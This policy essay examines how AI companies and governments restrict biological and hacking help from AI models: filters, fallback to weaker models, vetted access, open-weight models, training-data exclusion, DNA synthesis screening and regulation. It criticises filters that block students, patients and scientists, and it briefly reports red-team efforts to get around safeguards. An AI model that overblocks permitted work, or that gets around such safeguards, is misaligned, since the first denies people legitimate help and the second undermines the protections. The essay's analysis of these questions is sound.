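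Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on news of the pause, which came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. A one-day rise in the share price is poor evidence that holding back models costs the company little. If rivals keep releasing theirs, the cost will grow, and customers who leave may take their biology questions to a system with weaker limits.

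### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI put its most specialised biology abilities in a separate product, GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model launched in April 2026 that only vetted organisations can use. The company also has access programmes for biodefence and academic research. In its October safety report, OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High, which under its policy means the model needs safeguards against severe harm before release.

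Anthropic trains one very capable model and relies on filters to keep the public from using some of its abilities. Somebody who got past the filters could use the same abilities as a verified scientist, but not those the company also withholds from scientists. If OpenAI trains some abilities only into GPT-Rosalind, getting past ChatGPT's filters would not give access to them.

This advantage of a separate model is probably shrinking, because general models can now do some specialised biological work, and GPT-6.2 Astra outscores experts on difficult virology questions. OpenAI therefore still has to restrict biology on its public models, regardless of what it reserves for GPT-Rosalind.

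A separate model also has to be updated separately, so its users may have to choose between the newest general model and an older one with fewer limits. But its developer can design it around scientists' work and test it on their tasks. Which arrangement is better for vetted researchers depends on how quickly general models are improving. In 2026, Fable's score on scientific tasks tripled in about five months, and at that pace a specialised model could quickly fall behind.

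The programmes for biodefence and academia address a weakness of vetting. Shutting out people who work on detecting outbreaks or developing vaccines would do the most harm. Universities have less money than drug companies and fewer staff to handle applications, so a single standard designed for large companies would exclude many academics. A separate route for each group makes sense if the checks are also different.

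Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose on the BioTIER test, which suggests that Google DeepMind has also made a public model more cautious. The test treats every user as anonymous, so it cannot show whether a qualified scientist can get the refused answers another way.

### Missed requests and lost users

Companies publish fallback rates more readily than any other figures, and these rates measure how often filters inconvenience users. A low rate could come from an excellent filter that flags only dangerous requests or from a weak one that flags hardly anything. To judge how well a filter protects against misuse, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests get through and what the people who sent them could do with the answers.

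Anthropic has published more of this kind of evidence for cybersecurity than for biology. At the June launch, it reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty had found no general way around its safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. It included these results, and the outside testing it described in September, in its discussion of the cybersecurity filters. Neither announcement gives a comparable result for the biology filter, where a weakness could be just as important and much harder to notice.

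The five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 are the best public evidence of requests that its filters missed. None of the scientists used Fable or Mythos, so the cases do not show that the new filter failed. One user wrote the grant application on smallpox's virus family with Opus 5. If that user had asked Fable and set off the filter, Opus 5 would have answered under its own safeguards, so the case does show what help is still available after a fallback.

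For someone like this, the restriction on Fable takes away only the capability Fable has beyond Opus 5. That gap was small in the summer and is now large, at least on general scientific tasks, so the restriction probably protects more than it did at first. Its protection also depends on the safeguards around Opus 5, which did not block this project.

There is almost as little evidence about the people the restriction excludes. The first scientists waited about twelve weeks for a programme that Anthropic had promised within weeks, and those without an invitation waited longer. The September announcement and the November product pages omit the number of applicants, the number Anthropic has turned down and the time a decision takes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the vetting is closer to a mild burden, such as admitting 95% of qualified scientists within a few days, or a heavier one,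 such as admitting half of them after three months.

Some legitimate work has probably moved to other models, but it is unclear how much. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He was speaking about filters in general, and his customers are probably more often programmers than biologists. The Lassa researcher who got more help from DeepSeek is a clearer biological example, but that is only one case.

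Such moves can also distort the statistics. If biologists stop using Fable, live fallback rates fall even though the filter has not improved and nobody has gained access. The August figure came from Anthropic's own testing, which may have avoided this problem by running both classifiers on the same requests. Later comparisons based on ordinary traffic would be more vulnerable to it, because the people who triggered the old filter most often are the most likely to have left.

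The Anthropic case shows that a company can release a very strong general model while holding back most of one subject, and can then reduce the inconvenience to ordinary users within two months. Giving professionals access took longer than improving the filters. Students and patients could get most of their questions answered again in August, but scientists doing restricted research had to wait for an invitation or, from November, apply. It is not known whether the restrictions stopped an attack. The lack of a known attack since June doesn't help answer this, because there would very probably have been none anyway.

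## Do restrictions work for open models and specialised biology tools?

Anthropic could rewrite its biology filter two months after launch because people use Fable through the company's own service. Each request goes through Anthropic, which can check it, record it, pass it to a weaker model or close the sender's account. If testers find a weakness, the company can change the filter for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

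These restrictions don't work for an open-weight model, which users can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. The developer never sees the requests, has no account to close and cannot change copies people have already downloaded. Because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, some people use them through a hosting company. That company can filter requests, but only from its own customers.

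### What is left for hosted limits to do

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest public models by some months. Restricting a hosted model therefore withholds only the abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. The faster models improve, the larger that gap is. Fable's score on scientific tasks tripled between June and November, and at that pace even a five-month lead is a large difference in ability.

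But the protection is temporary for any particular ability. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had probably passed CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help to beginners. Open-weight models that trail by some months may be close to that level or already past it. Once one of them passes it, limits on hosted models will do much less to keep that kind of help from beginners. In SecureBio's tests, the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the restricted prompts, and users can remove those refusals.

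A company could respond by keeping its limits on the newest abilities and gradually dropping them for abilities that open-weight models already have.

A temporary limit can still be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ability would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic once anyone could use it. If limits on hosted models delay that by six months, until an open-weight model has the same ability, they avoid 0.2 percentage points of risk. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, Righetti's central estimate, the delay avoids 5,000 expected deaths. It is worth more if governments use the six months to strengthen other defences.

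Hosting also makes mistakes easier to correct. A developer that publishes weights and then discovers a dangerous ability can only warn people. Uncertainty in capability tests is therefore a stronger reason for caution about publishing a model than about hosting one.

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted ones lack. A drug company can run one on its own computers and keep an unpublished molecule secret. A scientist in a country outside a trusted-access programme can use one without anyone's approval. These benefits exist because no one controls access to the models, which also makes the models hard to restrict, so no rule can remove the danger and keep all of the benefit.

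### Most specialised tools have no safeguards

Restrictions are more common on chatbots than on biological design tools. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguard. They also report that 61.5% of the high-performing tools with high potential for misuse were fully open source, so anyone can download and alter them.

Chan and colleagues report that the analysis behind the second figure identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The 61.5% applies only to the subset of the 57 that the analysis classed as potentially dangerous, so reclassifying a few tools could change the percentage noticeably.

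The 3% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because most biological tools do not need a safeguard. For example, a program that predicts which mutations make wheat resistant to drought would gain little from one. More worryingly, the analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool's abilities would be for misuse and how accessible the tool was, so developers evidently weren't keeping the riskier tools more closed than the others.

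Many of these tools come from universities, where publishing the code is normal and helps other scientists check the work. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of defences against AI-enabled biological attack, says in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that drug companies already keep many of their tools and data private. Guerra is more concerned about open ones, including those from academic and research institutes.

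New tools are also appearing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. This makes the number of open tools harder to control, but it also means today's tools will soon be out of date. Restricting future tools could still keep the most capable ones out of general circulation, even though nobody can recall those already released.

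Open biological tools give companies another reason to limit hosted chatbots. General AI agents that can operate these tools may reduce the expertise needed to use them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). If a specialised tool is free but hard to use, limiting the agents that could operate it preserves some of that difficulty. This protection will also weaken as open-weight agents improve.

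### Why compute thresholds miss small models

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

Even the lower threshold is far above what many biological models need. In an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball gives the example of CodonBERT, a model for designing messenger RNA, the molecule used in some Covid-19 vaccines. Its makers trained it on four Nvidia A10 chips, and Ball puts the cost at about $1,000 on a cloud service.

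A rough calculation puts such a model far below the threshold. If an A10 chip costs $1 an hour, $1,000 buys 3.6 million seconds of computing. The chip can perform at most about 1.25 × 10^14 suitable operations a second, so the total is at most about 4.5 × 10^20. That is less than 1/200 of the biological threshold and less than 1/200,000 of the general one.

CodonBERT shows that a useful biological model can be small, because it has to learn only one kind of data and one kind of task, whereas a chatbot learns from text on nearly every subject. Nothing suggests that CodonBERT is dangerous. However, the amount of computation used to train a specialised model is a poor measure of what it can do. A regulator could lower the threshold to 10^20 operations, but the rule would then cover even some ordinary language models from 2018 and many harmless scientific projects.

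Ball adds that better software keeps reducing the computation a given ability requires. If a new design needs 10% less, the regulator would have to decide whether to lower the threshold by 10%, and the improvement might apply to only some models. Thresholds based on abilities, such as the if-then thresholds Berke and colleagues propose for biological tools, avoid this problem. But then someone has to test the tools, which is expensive because there are more than a thousand.

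### Controls on training data

A developer can also limit an open model before training it, by leaving hazardous material out of the data. This is attractive for open-weight models because it needs no filter, vetting or monitoring after release. The training data for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, excluded viral proteins, and the data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

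Excluding data from training has not proved to be a durable safeguard on its own. It also depends on each developer choosing to do it, since the data remain available to others.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data instead of relying on every developer. Its Biosecurity Data Levels sort biological data into five tiers by what an AI model could learn from them. The table outlines each tier.

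| Tier | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered by the higher tiers, which is the vast majority of biology |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause epidemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people |
| BDL-4 | Traits that make possible pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms |

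BDL-0 data would have no restrictions, and the controls would become stricter with each tier. The tiers are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar name. For instance, data in the third tier do not have to come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

The proposal would restrict only a narrow class of newly created data. Scientists have already published a great deal of information about pathogens, which governments could not realistically take back. Bloomfield and colleagues also want officials to lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then saves lives. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea of controlling data at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

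For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. These are secure computer systems where approved scientists can run their programs on the data but can't copy it, and can take out only results that have passed a check. Researchers in England use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study health records. These systems work well for statistics about patients, but they have not supported large AI training runs, which would need much more computing power.

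A model can also retain some of its training data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would bar scientists from exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. The restriction on a few datasets would then also cover the models trained on them, which nobody could publish as open-weight tools. Nearly all other biological models would be unaffected.

Bloomfield and colleagues think that data controls might help open science. If the most hazardous data were not generally available, publishing a model would be less risky, and its developer might need fewer built-in safeguards. The argument is plausible but assumes that models need the restricted data to acquire dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict features of viruses from more basic data. If future models learn enough from data that everyone has, the tiers will need revision. Bloomfield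 and colleagues call for experiments that measure how much each kind of data contributes to a model's abilities.

Restricting data would be a larger change in biology than in nuclear physics. During the atomic age, American policymakers treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produced it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that biological research mostly benefits society, so similar secrecy could slow work that saves lives. Guerra favours large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the small part most open to misuse. Scientists outside recognised institutions would have the same trouble getting approval as they do with AI tools.

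### The case for physical controls

A biological design on a computer must be made in a laboratory before it can infect anyone. In August 2026, scientists reported in *Science* that they had used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra stresses that this took elite scientists, well-equipped laboratories and tests of hundreds of designs, and that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) likewise describes the large amount of manual laboratory work as a barrier to making a weapon.

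Ball therefore argues that governments should regulate materials and equipment and mostly leave AI models alone. He says software is a form of knowledge, which spreads in ways governments cannot easily control. Regulating only the leading companies does not solve this, because other developers soon match the leaders' older models. In late 2023, the French company Mistral published a model that performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with about a quarter as many parameters.

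The people who most need to be stopped would ignore the rules. Ball argues that to keep dangerous models from them, a government would have to remove the models from the internet, along with the scientific data and free software that people could use to make new ones. He thinks this would require something like China's internet censorship system. Specialised laboratory equipment is easier to control, because a limited number of companies make it and restricting its sale limits speech and research much less.

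Ball prefers measures such as export rules for machines that make DNA and RNA, mandatory synthesis screening, and customer checks at data centres and at cloud laboratories, where automated equipment carries out experiments that customers order remotely. He also wants diplomats to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt these measures. He does not object to safety standards for AI in particular uses, such as medical devices. He compares these standards to a school choosing its textbooks, as opposed to a government banning all the others.

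Part of Ball's evidence is now out of date. He doubted that language models could help an attacker more than the internet already did, and cited a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between plans made with and without the models. The later trial by Scale AI and SecureBio contradicts his view for computer-based tasks, though laboratory results fit it better.

His argument about enforcement doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and it remains strong against any attempt to ban open-weight models everywhere. It is much weaker against a company's limits on its own hosted model. Anthropic, for example, did not have to censor the internet to send virology questions to Opus 5. Such a limit is worth having if it stops some attackers and its drawbacks are acceptable, even if a physical control would stop more.

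### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening is the best-developed physical control. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Under the proposed US requirements, as Guerra describes them, these companies would have to confirm that the customer is a legitimate researcher, check the order against a list of dangerous sequences, and keep a record that investigators can use later. Guerra wants the same rules to cover sales of the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

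*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the point in the chain where controls currently have the most leverage. A few suppliers and countries dominate production of complex genes. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It thinks coverage can be incomplete, partly because attackers who cannot tell which suppliers screen may be deterred from ordering.

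Some scientists have used their position as customers to encourage screening. In March 2024 more than 90 researchers who use AI to design proteins, including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, published voluntary commitments. One was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening practices. The pledge left their AI tools available and put the check where designs are turned into physical molecules.

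This places little burden on honest scientists, most of whom already give a supplier their name, address and institution. Orders are also better to screen than chatbot questions, because people order DNA far less often than they ask about biology, so a supplier can have someone examine each suspicious order and telephone the customer. The pledge does not bind attackers, but if enough customers insist on screening, suppliers that refuse will lose business.

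Voluntary screening still leaves gaps. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that US screening rules do not bind the whole private market and that safeguards on the most advanced AI models are also mostly voluntary. In June 2026 the chief executives of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to gene synthesis screening, and members of Congress have proposed legislation. AI companies have an obvious interest in rules that apply to other companies' products, but several have also restricted their own.

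*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that screening against fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It says this is well beyond today's most advanced AI systems but may be closer than it seems. Efforts to extend the lists are at an early stage and could fall behind advances in biology, partly because collecting the necessary data is slow.

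### How software and physical controls combine

Guerra calls screening necessary but not sufficient, and also wants controls on data and AI tools. Some skilled groups could manage without commercial suppliers, and others without AI. Using both kinds of control helps because an attacker who gets past one may fail at the other.

The table uses an invented example to show how this could work for 100 attackers, 90 of them novices and 10 skilled. Limits on AI models stop 60% of the novices and 10% of the skilled attackers. Screening stops 90% of the novices and 30% of the skilled attackers. Within each group, the two controls fail independently.

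| Controls in place | Novices not stopped | Skilled attackers not stopped | Total not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Limits on AI models | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| DNA screening | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Both | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.9 |

In this example, screening stops far more attackers than model limits do, as Ball would expect, but adding model limits reduces the number who get through from 16 to about 10. If screening failed completely, for instance because suppliers stopped doing it, model limits alone would still stop more than half of the attackers.

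The two controls together are least effective against skilled attackers. These attackers make up a tenth of the original group but nearly two-thirds of those who get past both controls, and they are also more likely to succeed afterwards. More controls of the same kind would help only if they were hard for skilled people to get around, or if something other than a barrier discouraged these attackers.

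The RAND study that Guerra led, published in August 2026, starts from this problem and recommends nine measures in four groups: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse early, and deterring attacks. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the study sorted possible attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biological research is close to America's.

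How well each measure works depends on the type of attacker. Controls on information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, who has no other source of either. They do much less against a state, which can employ its own virologists, make its own materials and run any open-weight model privately. But states are easier to deter, because they have governments, economies and territory that others can retaliate against. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

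Deterring a state from an attack depends partly on being able to trace the attack to its source, because a government that expects to be identified has more reason to hold back. Guerra proposes combining an early-warning system for new outbreaks with forensic methods that can identify where an engineered virus came from.

A country's ability to develop a vaccine and contain an epidemic quickly can also discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed. Guerra argues that governments have to demonstrate this ability publicly by responding quickly to natural outbreaks around the world. One example is CEPI's funding for rapid development of a vaccine against the Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Unlike filters, this defence saves lives even if nobody attempts an attack, and it doesn't block scientists' questions.

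Detection also differs between hosted and open models. An AI company may notice a strange series of questions, and a DNA supplier may notice an unusual order, but each could look harmless alone. ScholarPeer reports that RAND wants companies and government agencies to pool such warnings, though pooling records would also reveal more about innocent scientists. Using an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company, so investigators would have to rely more on suppliers.

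RAND's study covers only attacks about ten times as large as the Covid-19 pandemic or worse, and focuses on preventing a release. Righetti's central estimate is far below that scale. The best mix of measures could differ for smaller attacks, particularly those using toxins or other agents that do not spread.

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, observe that researchers have done much to measure the risk from AI in biology but have developed few practical steps to reduce it. One difficulty is that the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years to build, while open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only months. Limits on hosted models cannot hold back an ability long enough for the slower defences to be ready, so measures that governments could introduce sooner, such as mandatory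 screening, are especially valuable.

Several of the nine measures would also be weaker if the United States adopted them alone. A buyer could order DNA from a foreign supplier, and an American rule on publishing weights would not bind the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. Guerra therefore considers cooperation with China essential for access controls and early warning.

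## Who decides on the limits, and should they extend beyond biology?

Governments require some AI companies to assess biological risks, but mostly let the companies decide which questions a model will answer and for whom. The table lists the main European and American measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Binding |
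| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, mainly large companies | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Binding from January 2027 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Voluntary |
| US policy on DNA screening | Scientists with federal funding, and their suppliers | A condition of funding, in full force from October 2027 |

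### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

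The Act does not specify how to test a model for biological danger. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. According to the European Commission (2025), developers can rely on its safety and security chapter to meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* quotes the Commission's concern that some models could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. European rules do not put biology first, however, because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people.

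Specialised biological models may not be subject to these duties under the Commission's guidelines. Tech Policy Press sees this as a contradiction, since the Act's criteria for systemic risk mention work with biological sequences. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the developer of the protein-design model ESM3 should have these duties. The Act's wording is ambiguous about whether the developer does.

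In July 2025, when Britain had no binding law on developing the most advanced AI models, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a regulator to oversee their development. It also called for defences aimed specifically at the risks from biological design tools. Separate rules for these tools would avoid the question of whether a protein model counts as general-purpose.

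### What American law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the law does not cover a university group with a small biological tool. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

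SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one-to-many test. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, which matches the strict sense of uplift. But under the law, each company sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, so a company with a permissive framework could comply by publishing it and following it.

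President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including risks involving biosecurity, chemical threats and cybersecurity. However, a company could monitor its model's biological abilities closely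 without restricting any of them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the month. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that they must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim to" hold the first board review by then too, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Greenberg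 Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an executive order in June had also relied on a voluntary framework for the most capable models.

The strictest new federal rule concerns DNA rather than AI. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

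A scientist who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The accord has no comparable penalty for an AI company. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy but notes that it does not cover privately funded buyers and a later administration could revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market.

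### Why regulators cannot compare company tests

An October 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models.

Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one developer reports significant uplift and another reports little, the AI Office cannot easily tell whether the first model is more dangerous or its developer made a harder comparison.

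Tests have also focused on ordinary public releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. These programmes have looser safeguards and more skilled users. Evaluators learn little about what a dishonest scientist could do with Mythos by testing Fable with its public safeguards, even though both are the same underlying model.

GovAI adds that regulators can see little of how companies watch for signs of biological danger and respond to them, before or after a model's release. The public knows about the five scientists who used Claude for worrying research because Anthropic chose to publish their cases.

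The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access.
- Set up procedures to monitor models after release, refer concerns to people who can act on them, and report incidents.
- Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including deliberate attempts to defeat them.
- Link each capability threshold to a named response.
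- Report uplift in a standard format.

The if-then scheme that Berke and colleagues propose for biological design tools also centers on naming responses in advance. Reports on safeguards would be useful only if they were frequent, since a company can change its filters substantially within a week. Companies could adopt much of this now, but some recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

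GovAI belongs to a consortium that the AI Office hired to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to a February announcement by SecureBio (2026), another member. This gives GovAI relevant expertise but also an interest in the subject, since stricter testing rules could bring its partners more work.

None of the five priorities covers the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or the scientists a programme turns away. A regulator who received all of this information would learn a lot about how dangerous a model is, but very little about how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent.

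### The extension to cybersecurity

Limits on AI may extend to domains beyond biology. Companies restricted AI help with hacking at about the same time, and Anthropic has already loosened its limits. In April 2026 it reserved its strongest model for cyber defenders and operators of critical software. By September it let the public use a model that looks for software flaws but does not write attacks.

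Verified cybersecurity defenders had access to Mythos 5 about twelve weeks before the first biologists joined their own programme. One reason may be that early access does more good in their field. A defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days, whereas a vaccine takes months or years to develop and test.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used a different method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate, but the score was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

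Leaving data out of training probably works less well for hacking than for virology. A model that learns to read and repair ordinary software also learns much of what an attacker needs, and no developer would remove programming from a general model. Knowledge about particular viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Still, Moonshot had few alternatives, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model and the company can't filter what people ask their own copies.

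### What the one-to-many test would admit

Contagious agents are the strongest case for a limit because one act can cause vast harm, the harm can grow without further action by the attacker, and there are few smaller cases to learn from. Only a small part of hacking comes close to meeting these conditions. A self-spreading program that disabled hospitals or power stations would meet the first two but not the third, because defenders have long experience with computer worms.

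Most cybercrime does not meet these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI helps criminals break into 50,000 small businesses a year and each loses $20,000. The total is $1 billion, California's threshold for catastrophic damage from a single incident, but no single break-in comes near that figure. The losses are serious, but the police, banks and software makers would see thousands of cases and could respond to them.

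Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 divides hacking by activity rather than by the number of possible victims, which is sensible because it is rarely clear from a request how many people an attack would affect. The same technique could work against millions of computers if used on a popular program, but would affect only one company if used on that company's custom software. A filter cannot easily distinguish these cases, but it can often distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it. The one-to-many test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to restrict a domain than for writing filter rules.

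The test would exclude phishing, stalking, fake sexual images and advice on illegal drugs, which cause harm through many separate acts. It would also exclude most political persuasion, unless someone could describe how a single campaign might do sudden and irreversible harm. Conventional explosives are a difficult case because a large bombing can exceed the threshold of 50 victims in California's SB 53, but the harm does not keep growing afterwards. The law does not list help with ordinary explosives among its catastrophic risks.

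A company can still train its model to refuse a stalker, and can ban the stalker's account, even when the subject of the request falls outside this special category. The test only rules out blocking a large area of legitimate work in advance because a small part of it is harmful.

One existing limit fits the test badly. Anthropic sends a narrow set of requests about building large AI systems to a weaker model, although answering them would not directly injure anyone. The limit might be justified if it kept reckless developers from building dangerous models, but it could also protect Anthropic from competitors, so the company should have to justify it separately.

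### Could the limits spread to controversial subjects?

Once a company has a classifier, a weaker model to fall back on and staff to vet users, it can restrict another subject at little extra cost. The next might be explosives, and later ones might be election campaigning or a politically disputed medical treatment. Restrictions can spread this way without anyone planning it, because a company that faces a lawsuit over one answer can protect itself by restricting the whole topic. The users who lose harmless answers are scattered and have little influence.

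The evidence so far on whether limits are expanding is mixed. Anthropic narrowed its limits on biology in August and on hacking in September, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks in 2025. But Anthropic has also extended its biology limits to cheaper models, and the European Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. That assessment doesn't require them to block political questions, but a cautious company might do so because people disagree about when political persuasion, which is usually legal, becomes manipulation.

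The usual reply is that companies should publish their criteria and apply them to every proposed restriction. Some criteria are much harder to stretch than others. A company could call almost any unpopular subject "harmful" or "sensitive", but it could not plausibly claim that an answer about immigration policy would let one person kill thousands. The one-to-many test would therefore be useful even if regulators disagreed about the exact number of victims.

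Published criteria are weak protection if a company can rewrite them at will. OpenAI chose its five criteria itself and can change them. SB 53 helps somewhat, because it requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. That would make it hard for a company to add a new domain quietly, but it would not prevent a filter from expanding to block too much within a domain. Any reasonable criterion would have supported part of the biology restriction that Fable 5 launched with, but the filter also blocked students and patients.

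Expiry dates would deal with that problem more directly. Every restriction would end on a fixed date unless the company showed again that the ability was dangerous, that attackers could not easily get it elsewhere, and that the filter was not blocking too much harmless work. Governments already use a milder form, periodic review. The new DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require one every two years for the screening rules it proposes.

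Even two years is too long for a limit on AI models to run before its first review, because open-weight models may catch up well before then. Six months would be better. But a busy or careless company might let a necessary limit lapse. If a company misses the review deadline for a limit on the most dangerous material, the limit should therefore stay in place while outsiders review it. A limit on ordinary laboratory questions could be allowed to lapse.

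### Companies that choose among scientists

Trusted access lets a company decide which scientists can use the best tools. An early advantage can grow, because a laboratory that gets a strong model first may publish sooner, win the next grant and then look better qualified when it applies for the next model. Laboratories without access fall behind for reasons unrelated to the quality of their science.

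The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Anthropic sells its models to drug companies and employs its own protein designers, so it may have to judge applications from its competitors or its customers' competitors. There is no public evidence that it has favoured anyone, but outsiders could not easily detect favouritism because the company does not publish its acceptance rate or its reasons for refusals.

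Even a company that vets nobody must choose whether to give a dangerous model's restricted abilities to everyone or to no one. Governments could do the vetting instead, as they partly do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but they would have their own biases. Anthropic's biology programme, developed with the US government, began with American organisations only.

A right of appeal is the most direct remedy for a wrong refusal. The applicant would get a written reason for the refusal, and someone who did not handle the original application would decide the appeal within a fixed time. A company can explain that an affiliation was too weak or a document was missing without revealing how its filters work. Outside scientists could hear the hardest cases, particularly those involving a competitor.

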